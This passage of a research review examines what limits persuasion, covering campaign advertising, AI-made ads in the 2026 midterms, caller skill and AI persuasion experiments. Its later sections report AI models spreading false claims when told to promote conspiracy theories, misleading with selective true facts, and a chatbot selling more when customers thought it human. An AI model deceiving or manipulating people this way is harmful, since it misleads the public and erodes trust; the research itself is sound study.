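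A cheaper way of contacting voters would have the same problem. If both campaigns got it at once, each could contact more people, but neither would gain much. A campaign would gain most if it had the method and its opponent did not.

Cancellation between opposing campaigns cannot explain all the small effects, though. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, only one side's advertising differed between the treatment and control groups, and the effects were still tiny. Allcott and colleagues removed both sides' advertisements, so opposite effects could have cancelled out in the overall result. But users mostly saw advertisements from the party they already supported, and removing them had no detectable effect among either Democrats or Republicans when each group was analyzed separately.

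Cancellation doesn't explain much in commercial advertising either. *Brand Marketing* summarises research by Danaher, Bonfrer and Dhar suggesting that a brand's advertisements work less well when rivals advertise in the same week. But Shapiro and colleagues found that advertising by a brand's main competitor had an average effect of about zero on the brand's sales, sometimes taking customers away and sometimes drawing new ones to the whole category. They also accounted for competitors' spending when they estimated their low elasticities.

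### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 congressional elections were the first in which American campaigns spent heavily on advertisements made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began counting them in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and had found at least $19.7 million of spending by late May. Its update *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed 164 advertisements and just under $80 million by early September. The count reached 220 advertisements and at least $137 million by mid-October, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

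Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026). That implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

These totals are certainly too low. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made advertisements through disclaimers, news reports and its staff's own viewing, but no federal rule requires a disclaimer. In September, 69% of the advertisements on its list had none. Its co-director Michael Franz said in May that the group catches obvious deepfakes, which show people doing things they never did, but misses subtler uses. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, and the gap between the parties may partly reflect Republicans' preference for obvious deepfakes.

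The totals are also estimates of what sponsors paid to show the advertisements on television and online, not of what they spent on AI. Sponsors would have had to pay most of that money however they made the advertisements.

Several commentators concluded from the results that the advertisements had failed. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) also reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the fullest argument. Republicans did most of the spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if their AI-made advertisements had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

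The advertisements may have failed, but election results can't show that they did. Republicans might have lost by more without them. Sponsors also chose where to run the advertisements, and if they spent most in races that were slipping away, the advertisements would look harmful even if they helped. Comparing the results with polls doesn't solve this, because many AI-made advertisements had been running for months, and any effect they had would have shown up in both the polls and the final vote.

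The sums were also too small for their effect to be distinguishable from a four-point polling error. Total advertising spending in the election passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the identified AI-made advertisements made up less than 3% of it. Even if they were twice as persuasive per dollar as ordinary ones, their extra effect would have equaled that of only $187 million of ordinary advertising.

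Other spending was changing at the same time. Republicans' lead in Senate advertising shrank from $113 million in the second half of September to about $70 million in the following two weeks, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). To learn what AI contributed, a campaign would have to show an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one in others, with the same airtime in both.

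### What cheap production changes

Large campaigns spend much less on making an advertisement than on showing it. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 showing each of the 220 advertisements on the October list. If AI saved $30,000 on making each one and the sponsor spent the savings on airtime, it could show the advertisement about 5% more often. At an elasticity of 0.1, a company that increased its advertising by 5% would sell about 0.5% more. At the median elasticity found by Shapiro and colleagues, it would sell less than 0.1% more.

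The price of airtime can easily matter more than the cost of making ads. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Democrats Hold Slight Lead in Senate Advertising* (2014), Franz pointed out that American television stations must offer candidates their lowest rate in the 60 days before an election but can charge outside groups more. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, outside groups accounted for 82.5% of advertising spending for most of September. A campaign that raised more of its own money could have got more extra showings from the discount than from free production.

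Small campaigns stand to gain more. A candidate for county office with $5,000 to spend could not previously pay both to make a professional advertisement and to show it. With AI, nearly all of the $5,000 can go toward reaching voters. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's results suggest that advertising works best in little-known contests like this one, so cheap production may have its largest effects there.

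A rich campaign can also use cheap production to make fifty versions of an advertisement, then pay to show only the best one. How much it gains depends on how widely the versions differ in persuasiveness and on whether anyone can tell which is best.

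## How much do human persuaders differ in skill, and do they tire?

Canvassers and callers vary in quality just as advertisements do, but a campaign can't have its best caller talk to everyone the way it can show everyone its best advertisement. A machine can repeat its best performance in every conversation, at any hour. How much this helps depends on how much human persuaders differ in skill and how much worse they get as they tire.

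### Telling skill from luck

Some callers will rank above others even if all are equally good, because some will have spoken to friendlier people and some will have been lucky. A campaign can deal with the first problem by assigning people to callers at random, but accounting for luck requires statistical analysis.

The usual method is a random-effects model, which treats each caller's observed result as a true effect plus chance error. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up:

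variance of observed results = τ² + s²

Here τ is the standard deviation of the callers' true effects, and s is the standard error of one caller's result, which depends on how many people that caller spoke to. Subtracting s² from the observed variance of the callers' results gives an estimate of τ².

Suppose 100 callers each speak to 400 people, and about half of those people support the campaign afterwards. The standard error of each caller's result is 2.5 percentage points. If the callers' true effects have a standard deviation of one point, the best result will typically be about 6.7 points above average. But if all the callers were equally effective, it would still be about 6.3 points above.

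To estimate how good an individual caller really is, statisticians pull the observed result towards the average, which they call shrinkage:

estimated true effect = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (observed result − average)

The fraction here is 1/(1 + 6.25), or 0.14, so the caller who scored 6.7 points above average is probably only about 0.9 points better than a typical colleague.

More conversations make the scores more reliable. With 2,500 conversations per caller, half of the variance in scores would reflect real differences between callers. At 12 conversations an hour, that would take each caller about 208 hours, and everyone they spoke to would have to answer a follow-up survey. Repeated contests also reduce the role of luck. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found some of the human persuaders for *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) through a four-round tournament.

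### What consistency could gain

If true effects follow a bell curve, a persuader who just makes the top 2% is about two standard deviations above average. The gain from raising everyone from average to that level depends on the spread:

| Standard deviation of true effects, points | Gain from raising everyone to the top 2%, points | Conversations per caller before scores are half skill |
|---|---|---|
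| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 625 |

A gain of two points would matter a great deal in a general election, where it would more than quadruple Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate of 0.58 points for late personal contact. In the Philadelphia primary, it would raise the effect from about 11 points to 13.

Human campaigns can get only a small part of this gain by choosing their staff carefully. If the campaign in the example kept only the top-scoring half of its callers, its average effect would rise by about 0.3 points, because the scores depend mostly on luck.

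Consistency alone doesn't make a team more persuasive. If half the callers persuade one person in 100 and the other half persuade five, the team does exactly as well as one in which everyone persuades three. A machine that performs identically every time therefore helps only if it performs better than the human average.

Consistency is more useful in jobs where variation itself does harm. Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,000 job applicants who were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI or a human recruiter. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, which Henkel links to interviews that were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. Differences between interviewers make it harder for recruiters to compare applicants, but persuaders don't have to make such comparisons.

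### Volunteers, professionals and salespeople

Early experiments on turnout suggested that volunteers were much better callers than paid staff. Green and Gerber found that professional phone banks did not raise turnout. Nickerson (2006) ran eight experiments with volunteers and argued in *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout* that brief calls could raise turnout if they were personal enough.

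Nickerson (2007), in *Quality Is Job One*, found the opposite in a larger experiment, which compared professional and volunteer phone banks during the 2002 congressional elections and included over 100,000 people. The professional calls raised turnout, and the volunteer calls were ineffective. Nickerson concluded that the quality of a call matters more than whether the caller is paid. Tone and timing appeared to matter more than the message, and the effects faded substantially with time. Phone banks can therefore differ enough for one to work and another to fail, but these results don't show how much callers within a phone bank differ.

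Volunteers may also share a weakness that choosing the best of them would not remove. Enos and Hersh (2015), in *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers*, surveyed workers on Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. Those who spoke to swing voters were ideologically extreme and unrepresentative of the population. They cared about unusual issues and misunderstood which issues mattered to the voters. Enos and Hersh found little evidence that the campaign had corrected for this.

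Recruiting more typical volunteers might not help overall. *Campaign Principal-Agent Problems* (Chewning, Green and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which moderate volunteers may keep closer to the campaign's message but more ideological ones may work longer hours. A machine avoids this trade-off because it doesn't need enthusiasm to keep working. But the survey of Obama's workers didn't measure how many voters they persuaded, so we can't tell from it how much a campaign would gain by replacing them.

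Sales totals are a poor measure of a persuader's skill, although managers often judge by them. A seller who makes 100 calls a day and sells to 4% of customers will sell twice as much as one who makes 50 calls with the same success rate. A better territory can also raise sales without greater skill.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows a fairer comparison. It studied a Chinese lender with more than 2,000 debt collectors, which randomly assigned overdue debts to its callers each day, so no caller was routinely given easier debts. On the first day of calling, callers with more than four months' experience collected 1.1 percentage points more of the overdue money than newer ones. Human callers overall collected about 27% of the overdue money that day, so the difference was about 4% of what they collected.

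Effort mattered about as much as experience. Callers who had left the shortest gaps between calls in the previous month collected 1.4 points more than those who had left the longest. Some of that difference may reflect skill, since energetic callers may also be better at talking to borrowers.

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) found a much larger difference. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. Their results imply that proficient human callers sold about four times as much as inexperienced ones.

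The two results conflict less than they seem to. Many late borrowers would have paid without a call, so a difference of 1.1 points could be a large share of what the calls added. The sales experiment also compared groups that were probably near the two ends of the range of skill. Neither study gives the standard deviation of skill among ordinary colleagues, which is needed to work out what a campaign could gain.

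### Do persuaders get worse as they tire?

There is little evidence on whether human persuaders tire. Comparing a caller's morning and evening results doesn't isolate fatigue, because people who answer the phone at 11 in the morning differ from those who answer at seven at night. To separate the effect of hours worked from the effect of time of day, researchers would have to vary when callers' shifts start and randomly assign the people they call to an early or late part of a shift.

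The debt-collection study comes closest to testing whether persuaders tire, but it did not measure performance within a shift. Borrowers first called at a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day than those first called on a weekday, and the difference faded after about three days. Tired callers could be the reason, but borrowers may also behave differently at weekends.

Human callers also made far fewer calls as debts got older, while the AI kept calling almost twice a day for a year. Choi and colleagues suggest that this persistence helped the AI recover some ground after the first month. But the human callers may have called less because the remaining borrowers were unlikely to pay, rather than because of fatigue.

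INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times Compared to Some Human Employees*, a press release about the sales experiment, points out that machines never get tired or have "bad days", but this doesn't show how much tiredness hurts human sellers' performance.

Even severe fatigue might not reduce average effects by much. If a canvasser were half as persuasive in the last two hours of an eight-hour shift, the average effect over the day would fall by 12.5%. If Kalla and Broockman's 0.58-point effect already included such a loss, removing it would raise the effect to only 0.66 points.

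### A sales chatbot that customers took for a person

In the 2019 sales experiment, the chatbot sold as much as the proficient callers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones, as long as customers did not know it was a chatbot. It used much simpler technology than today's AI models, but the calls were highly structured, so it could match good sellers without handling a wide-ranging conversation.

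When the company told customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a machine, purchases fell by about 80%, and the chatbot sold roughly a fifth less than the inexperienced callers. Customers spoke more curtly and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Its abilities had not changed, so the loss came from customers' attitude to machines. The loss was smaller when the company told customers later in the call, and customers with experience of AI reacted less badly.

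Newer evidence suggests that the penalty for disclosing AI may be smaller for political messages. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) tested AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved opinion by an average of 9.74 scale points. Messages labelled as AI-written moved people 1.04 points less than those labelled as human-written, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with a penalty of up to 2.89 points, about 30% of the average effect, compared with the 80% fall in sales. But reading a short argument in a survey is very different from deciding on the phone whether to buy something from a stranger.

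Newer synthetic voices also seem to have closed much of the gap with human ones. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports a survey experiment with about 4,100 American adults. The persuasiveness of a recorded caller was the strongest predictor of compliance, whether or not listeners thought the caller was an AI.

### Why AI debt collectors did worse than people

Debt collection is a harder test because the caller is asking people for money. The AI that Choi and colleagues studied between 2021 and 2023 spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from scripts.

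In the main experiment, the lender randomly assigned some debts to AI callers for the first four days and others to people. After one day, the AI callers had collected 8.8 percentage points less of the overdue money than the people had, or about a third less. By the fourth day, the gap had reached 12 points. Human callers then took over the AI's debts, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points within a month.

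Choi and colleagues found that the AI's longer gaps between calls explained only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap. Slower follow-up after a borrower promised to pay might explain another 1.4. Another possible cause is that human callers sometimes rang borrowers' relatives and colleagues. In April 2022 the lender stopped both people and machines from doing this early in the process, but the AI still collected 9.4 points less over the first three days of calling.

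About the same share of AI and human calls ended within ten seconds, so borrowers did not simply hang up on the AI. But the AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average, after adjusting for the time of day, and varied less in length. This is consistent with a script that could not respond well to complicated situations.

The AI was also 21 percentage points less likely than human callers to get a promise to repay in the first call each borrower answered, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who made none, compared with 13 points for the AI. A promise to a machine may feel less binding, but the AI and the human callers may also have gotten promises from different kinds of borrower.

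A modern AI model would probably hold a better conversation, but it might not make promises feel more binding. The lender's upgrades give only limited guidance, because none of them let the AI converse freely. The largest improvement, mostly in recognising and understanding speech, raised early collections by three points, a quarter of the gap.

The AI's early calls may also have done lasting harm. A year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less than those called only by people. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment. Weak first calls by inexperienced staff left no lasting gap. But even those callers did much better than the AI, so Choi and colleagues could not rule out that a person as ineffective as the AI would have done the same damage.

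### The same caller with a different voice

Researchers can also use machines to test one part of human skill at a time. A man and a woman who call voters differ in word choice as well as voice, and even trained actors struggle to keep their manner of speaking constant. An AI caller can follow the same instructions with either a male or a female voice.

Political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive, in an experiment with about 4,300 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to discuss spending on either national defence or aid to the poor (Dolan, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, 2026). The AI callers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 synthetic voices, and argued against each participant's position for two or three minutes (*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*,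 in the Russian newspaper Век, 2026).

Participants' views moved towards the AI's position on average, although the researchers had told them they would be talking to an AI. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women's views tended to move more than men's.

Voice may still matter for particular arguments. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research team's summary, reports important penalties for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. These penalties are described as small and the analysis as exploratory, so they need another test. Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) also argue in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* that no single voice is best everywhere, based on five field experiments with 123,946 automated calls.

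The political experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person. It does suggest that, on average, whether a voice is male or female explains little of the difference between good and bad persuaders. The AI had the same instructions and knowledge with either voice, and those may matter more.

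## Would persuaders do better if they knew more and could answer every objection?

Lack of knowledge does limit persuaders, since sellers who learn techniques from better colleagues sell more, and AI models change more minds when they supply more facts. But the gains for human sellers are too small to explain why general-election campaigns persuade so few people, and AI models can persuade people to adopt false beliefs about as well as they can persuade them to drop such beliefs.

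### What it takes to answer an objection

To answer an objection, a persuader has to recognise what is really bothering the listener, recall a relevant fact, and explain it in terms the listener accepts, all before the listener loses interest.

Suppose a canvasser asks a woman at her door to support a new bus lane, and she replies that the neighbourhood can't afford it. His script has an answer about cost, so he tells her that the lane would cost each household only $12 a year. She shrugs and closes the door. She owns a shop on the route, and she meant that she was afraid of losing her deliveries if vans could no longer stop outside. A better canvasser would have asked what she meant, remembered that vans could still unload before ten in the morning, and explained how her deliveries could continue. If he had needed five minutes to look up the rule, she would probably have gone back inside.

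A longer script might have included the unloading rule, but the canvasser still wouldn't have learned from it that the objection was about deliveries. Short briefings also have to focus on the most common objections, and each one added comes up less often than the last.

Invented figures can illustrate how much a canvasser might gain from knowing more. Suppose he recognises the real objection 70% of the time, knows a relevant fact 50% of the time, expresses it acceptably 80% of the time and responds quickly enough 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, he answers 22% of objections successfully. Perfect knowledge would raise that to 45%, and recognising every objection as well would raise it to 64%.

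Some objections can't be answered with facts. The psychologist Kerem Oktar told the science magazine Nautilus that some beliefs tie people to their families, religions or political groups. He doesn't expect information alone to have a large effect on such beliefs.

### Sharing what good sellers know

The best evidence that knowledge limits human persuaders comes from *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020), a study of an American call centre where sellers answered calls from potential customers for television, phone and internet packages. The company assigned calls at random, yet sellers at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than those at the 25th, even after the researchers allowed for luck. Managers and sellers thought differences in knowledge were part of the reason.

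The researchers paired 653 sellers for four weeks. In the comparison group, the company only displayed each pair's results. Pairs in a second group received worksheets with instructions to discuss their difficulties and write down each other's advice. Pairs in a third group could earn rewards for raising their joint revenue, and those in a fourth got the worksheets and could also earn the rewards.

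Revenue per call rose by 24% among the pairs who shared advice and by 13% among those who were only offered rewards. Offering both worked about as well as advice alone. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, the sellers who had shared advice were still bringing in 18% to 21% more than the comparison groups, while the effect of the rewards had disappeared. This suggests the rewards made people try harder for a while and the conversations taught them something. In the published version, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues more cautiously put the average gain from advice at over 15%.

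The pattern of gains also fits this explanation. Weak sellers who worked with strong ones improved most. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to present a bundle of products or what to do when a customer had trouble with a credit check. Others contained only encouragement, such as "stay positive". Sellers who wrote down specific advice had the largest lasting gains.

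However, these customers had phoned the company, and many were probably ready to buy. Some of the extra revenue came from knowing which products and discounts to offer, which is different from changing a reluctant person's mind. A gain of that size would also make little difference to a general-election campaign. Kalla and Broockman estimate that late personal contact has an effect of 0.58 percentage points, and if better knowledge increased that by 24%, it would be 0.72.

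People can also absorb only so much advice. In *Coaching Sales Agents?*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 429 sales agents to a human coach or to AI software that analysed their conversations and gave feedback. Compared with human coaching, the software helped middle-ranked agents most. It gave the weakest agents more feedback than they could use, and the strongest disliked taking advice from a machine. In a second experiment that limited the amount of feedback, the weakest agents improved substantially.

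Nan Jia and colleagues ran a telemarketing experiment that used AI to save sellers' time. They randomly assigned 3,144 potential credit-card customers to ordinary sales teams or to teams with a chatbot, which made the first approach and passed on only the people who seemed interested. The Translational Research Center's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) reports that the sellers with AI support successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions that the chatbot had not been trained to handle, and that sales nearly doubled.

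The chatbot supplied none of those answers, so the experiment doesn't show what better knowledge would achieve, but it does show that extra time is not a good substitute. Luo, Jia and colleagues, in *From Mundane to Creative*, explain that interested customers asked harder questions. Skilled sellers used the time they saved to work out new answers, but weaker ones struggled to find any and became demoralised. The experiment had only 40 sellers, so its estimate of the difference between the two groups is imprecise.

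### Answering each person's own reasons

An AI model can draw on far more facts than a seller can memorise, and it can choose them to fit what a person has just written. Conspiracy theories are a good test because believers often know more about a theory than the sceptics who argue with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that standard rebuttals fail because they don't address the particular evidence each believer finds convincing.

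In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group discussed a neutral subject with the same model. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%. The original article reported that belief fell 16.8 scale points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

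Those exact figures need some caution because *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Meagan Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%.

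The model achieved this almost entirely with accurate information. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of the checked claims to be true and none to be false.

Later experiments examined why the conversations work. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that they work even when participants think the AI is a person, so the novelty of talking to a machine doesn't seem to be the reason. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people, and most of the changes did not eliminate the effect.

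How the model presents its facts may also matter less than one might expect. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two kinds of conversation on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In one, the model fitted its information to the person's claim, and in the other it also appealed to the person's values. Both worked better than simply stating that the claim was wrong, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the model checked facts in both versions, so the experiment didn't test whether appeals to values would work without facts.

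Relevant facts should be harder to find just after an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in that situation in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The chatbots were able to counter conspiracy theories that were still emerging, according to Uko (2026) in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

### Do more facts make a model more persuasive?

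The largest study of what makes AI conversations persuasive found that facts worked better than any other approach it tested. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

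The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, describe what other people think, or draw out the listener's views before arguing, as deep canvassers do. Another was to use techniques from parliamentary debates, and the last was to choose among all of these.

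Telling models to use facts produced an average effect of 10.60 scale points, compared with 8.34 for the simple instructions. The next-best approach beat the simple instructions by only 1.37 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instructions. But models may be bad at deep canvassing, so this result doesn't show that facts would work better for a human canvasser.

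Being able to respond also seemed to help. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. Some of that gain may have come from the extra time and information rather than answering objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, by using GPT-4o to list the claims in every AI message. For example, "this bus lane cut journey times by 20%" would count as a claim, but "bus lanes are a good idea" would not. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

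Two professional fact-checkers did the same work as the model on 198 messages. Their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The automatic ratings are therefore good enough for comparing large groups of conversations, although many individual ratings may be wrong.

The researchers compared averages for the eight sets of instructions because comparing individual conversations would have been misleading. An interested participant might ask more questions, leading the model to make more claims, and might also be easier to persuade. Models made more claims under the instructions that persuaded people most, with a correlation of 0.77. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more scale points of persuasion.

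Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, we can be confident that the instructions caused the differences in persuasion. We can be less confident that the claims did, because telling a model to use facts may also make it write longer messages or sound more certain. The correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight sets of instructions.

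The study's results suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. In one test, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, but they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of that gain. The chosen replies may have contained more relevant facts, or been better in ways unrelated to facts.

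More direct tests forbid a model to use facts or slow it to human speed. Speed may well matter, because a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts. To match that in nine minutes, a canvasser would need to make a relevant, checkable claim about every 22 seconds, even if the voter never spoke.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

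The same instructions made that model less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 62% of its claims as accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A typical conversation would have contained nine or ten inaccurate claims when the model was told to use facts, and about two otherwise.

Combining the most persuasive models and methods increased both persuasion and inaccuracy. The average effect was 15.9 scale points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

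False claims don't seem to have made these conversations persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make up information, which did not significantly change its persuasiveness. But that was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of accurate ones.

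False claims can persuade people even if they have no special advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. AI models then argued for or against it, with permission to lie in most of the experiments. The table gives the average change in belief, in scale points, from before to after the conversation.

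| Model | Rise when told to argue for the theory | Fall when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, so belief in the theory fell. The other models raised belief about as well as they lowered it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

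Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as before. It could still mislead people with true statements, for example by listing suspicious facts and leaving out their innocent explanations.

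Corrections worked well in these experiments. In the first, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, many people would never see a correction. They may also be slow to look for one, since McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people put more trust in chatbots that are more conversational, even when the chatbots are wrong.

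Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories raised the share of people who would publish a post opposing them by 22.2 percentage points. Arguments for the theories raised the share who would publish a supportive post by at most 8.8 points with any model, although most models had changed private beliefs about equally in both directions. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe.

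### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Persuaders often want people to act, and facts seem less useful for that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants signed by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with conversations on a neutral subject, conversations about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

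The second experiment compared eight approaches. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the approaches raised it by 23.7. Participants reported learning more from the approaches that changed their opinions most, but not from those that produced the most signatures.

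Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between an approach's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The correlation was 0.18 across only eight approaches, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The approaches also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so any relationship would have been hard to detect.

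The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but won signatures mainly from people who already did. Existing supporters have few objections to the cause, so a persuader with more facts has little to add. They are more likely not to have signed because they had never heard of the petition, were busy, or doubted it would achieve anything.

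## Can persuaders learn what works?

Persuaders get little feedback on whether their messages work. A seller sees whether the customer buys, but a canvasser who argues for a bus lane usually gets a polite nod and never learns how the person voted. Even a voter who says "you've convinced me" may have supported the lane already, or might have come to support it without the visit. A randomised experiment can show whether the message changed people's minds, but it needs far more people than most canvassers will ever meet.

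### How many conversations it takes

Suppose 51% of voters support the bus lane after hearing about safety, and 50% after hearing about journey times. To detect a difference of d between two messages, an experiment needs this many people per message:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share who support the lane, about 0.5. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the messages are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.01, each message needs 39,200 people. At 20 conversations a shift, each message takes 1,960 shifts, so a canvasser who worked 250 shifts a year would need nearly 16 years to compare the two.

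| True difference, points | People per message | Shifts per message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 392 | 20 |
| 5 | 1,568 | 78 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 490 |
| 1 | 39,200 | 1,960 |
| 0.5 | 156,800 | 7,840 |

Researchers can cut these sample sizes by asking people about their views beforehand. If the earlier answers explain 80% of the variation in the later ones, detecting a one-point difference takes 7,840 people per message instead of 39,200.

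A canvasser can benefit from evidence with less certainty than this. If she tried each message on 200 people and kept the one that did better, she would choose correctly about 58% of the time. With 2,500 people per message, that would rise to about 76%. But she would have to find out what every voter thought afterwards.

Companies have the same difficulty, even though they can reach millions of people and track what each one buys. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, the advertising cost 14 cents per person, and customers spent an average of $7 while it ran. To earn a 25% return, the advertising had to raise that average by 35 cents. But most customers bought rarely and spent a lot when they did, so the standard deviation of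 sales was $75. With the variance of sales in place of p(1 − p), the formula gives about 720,000 people in each group.

An experiment of that size would show only that the advertising had some effect. Finding out whether the advertising was worth the money is harder, and only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is over 100 percentage points wide, so a company with an estimated return of 25% might have lost a quarter of its money or made a 75% profit.

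### Can professionals tell which messages will work?

With so little feedback, long experience may not produce good judgement. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security, from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. They measured the messages' effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

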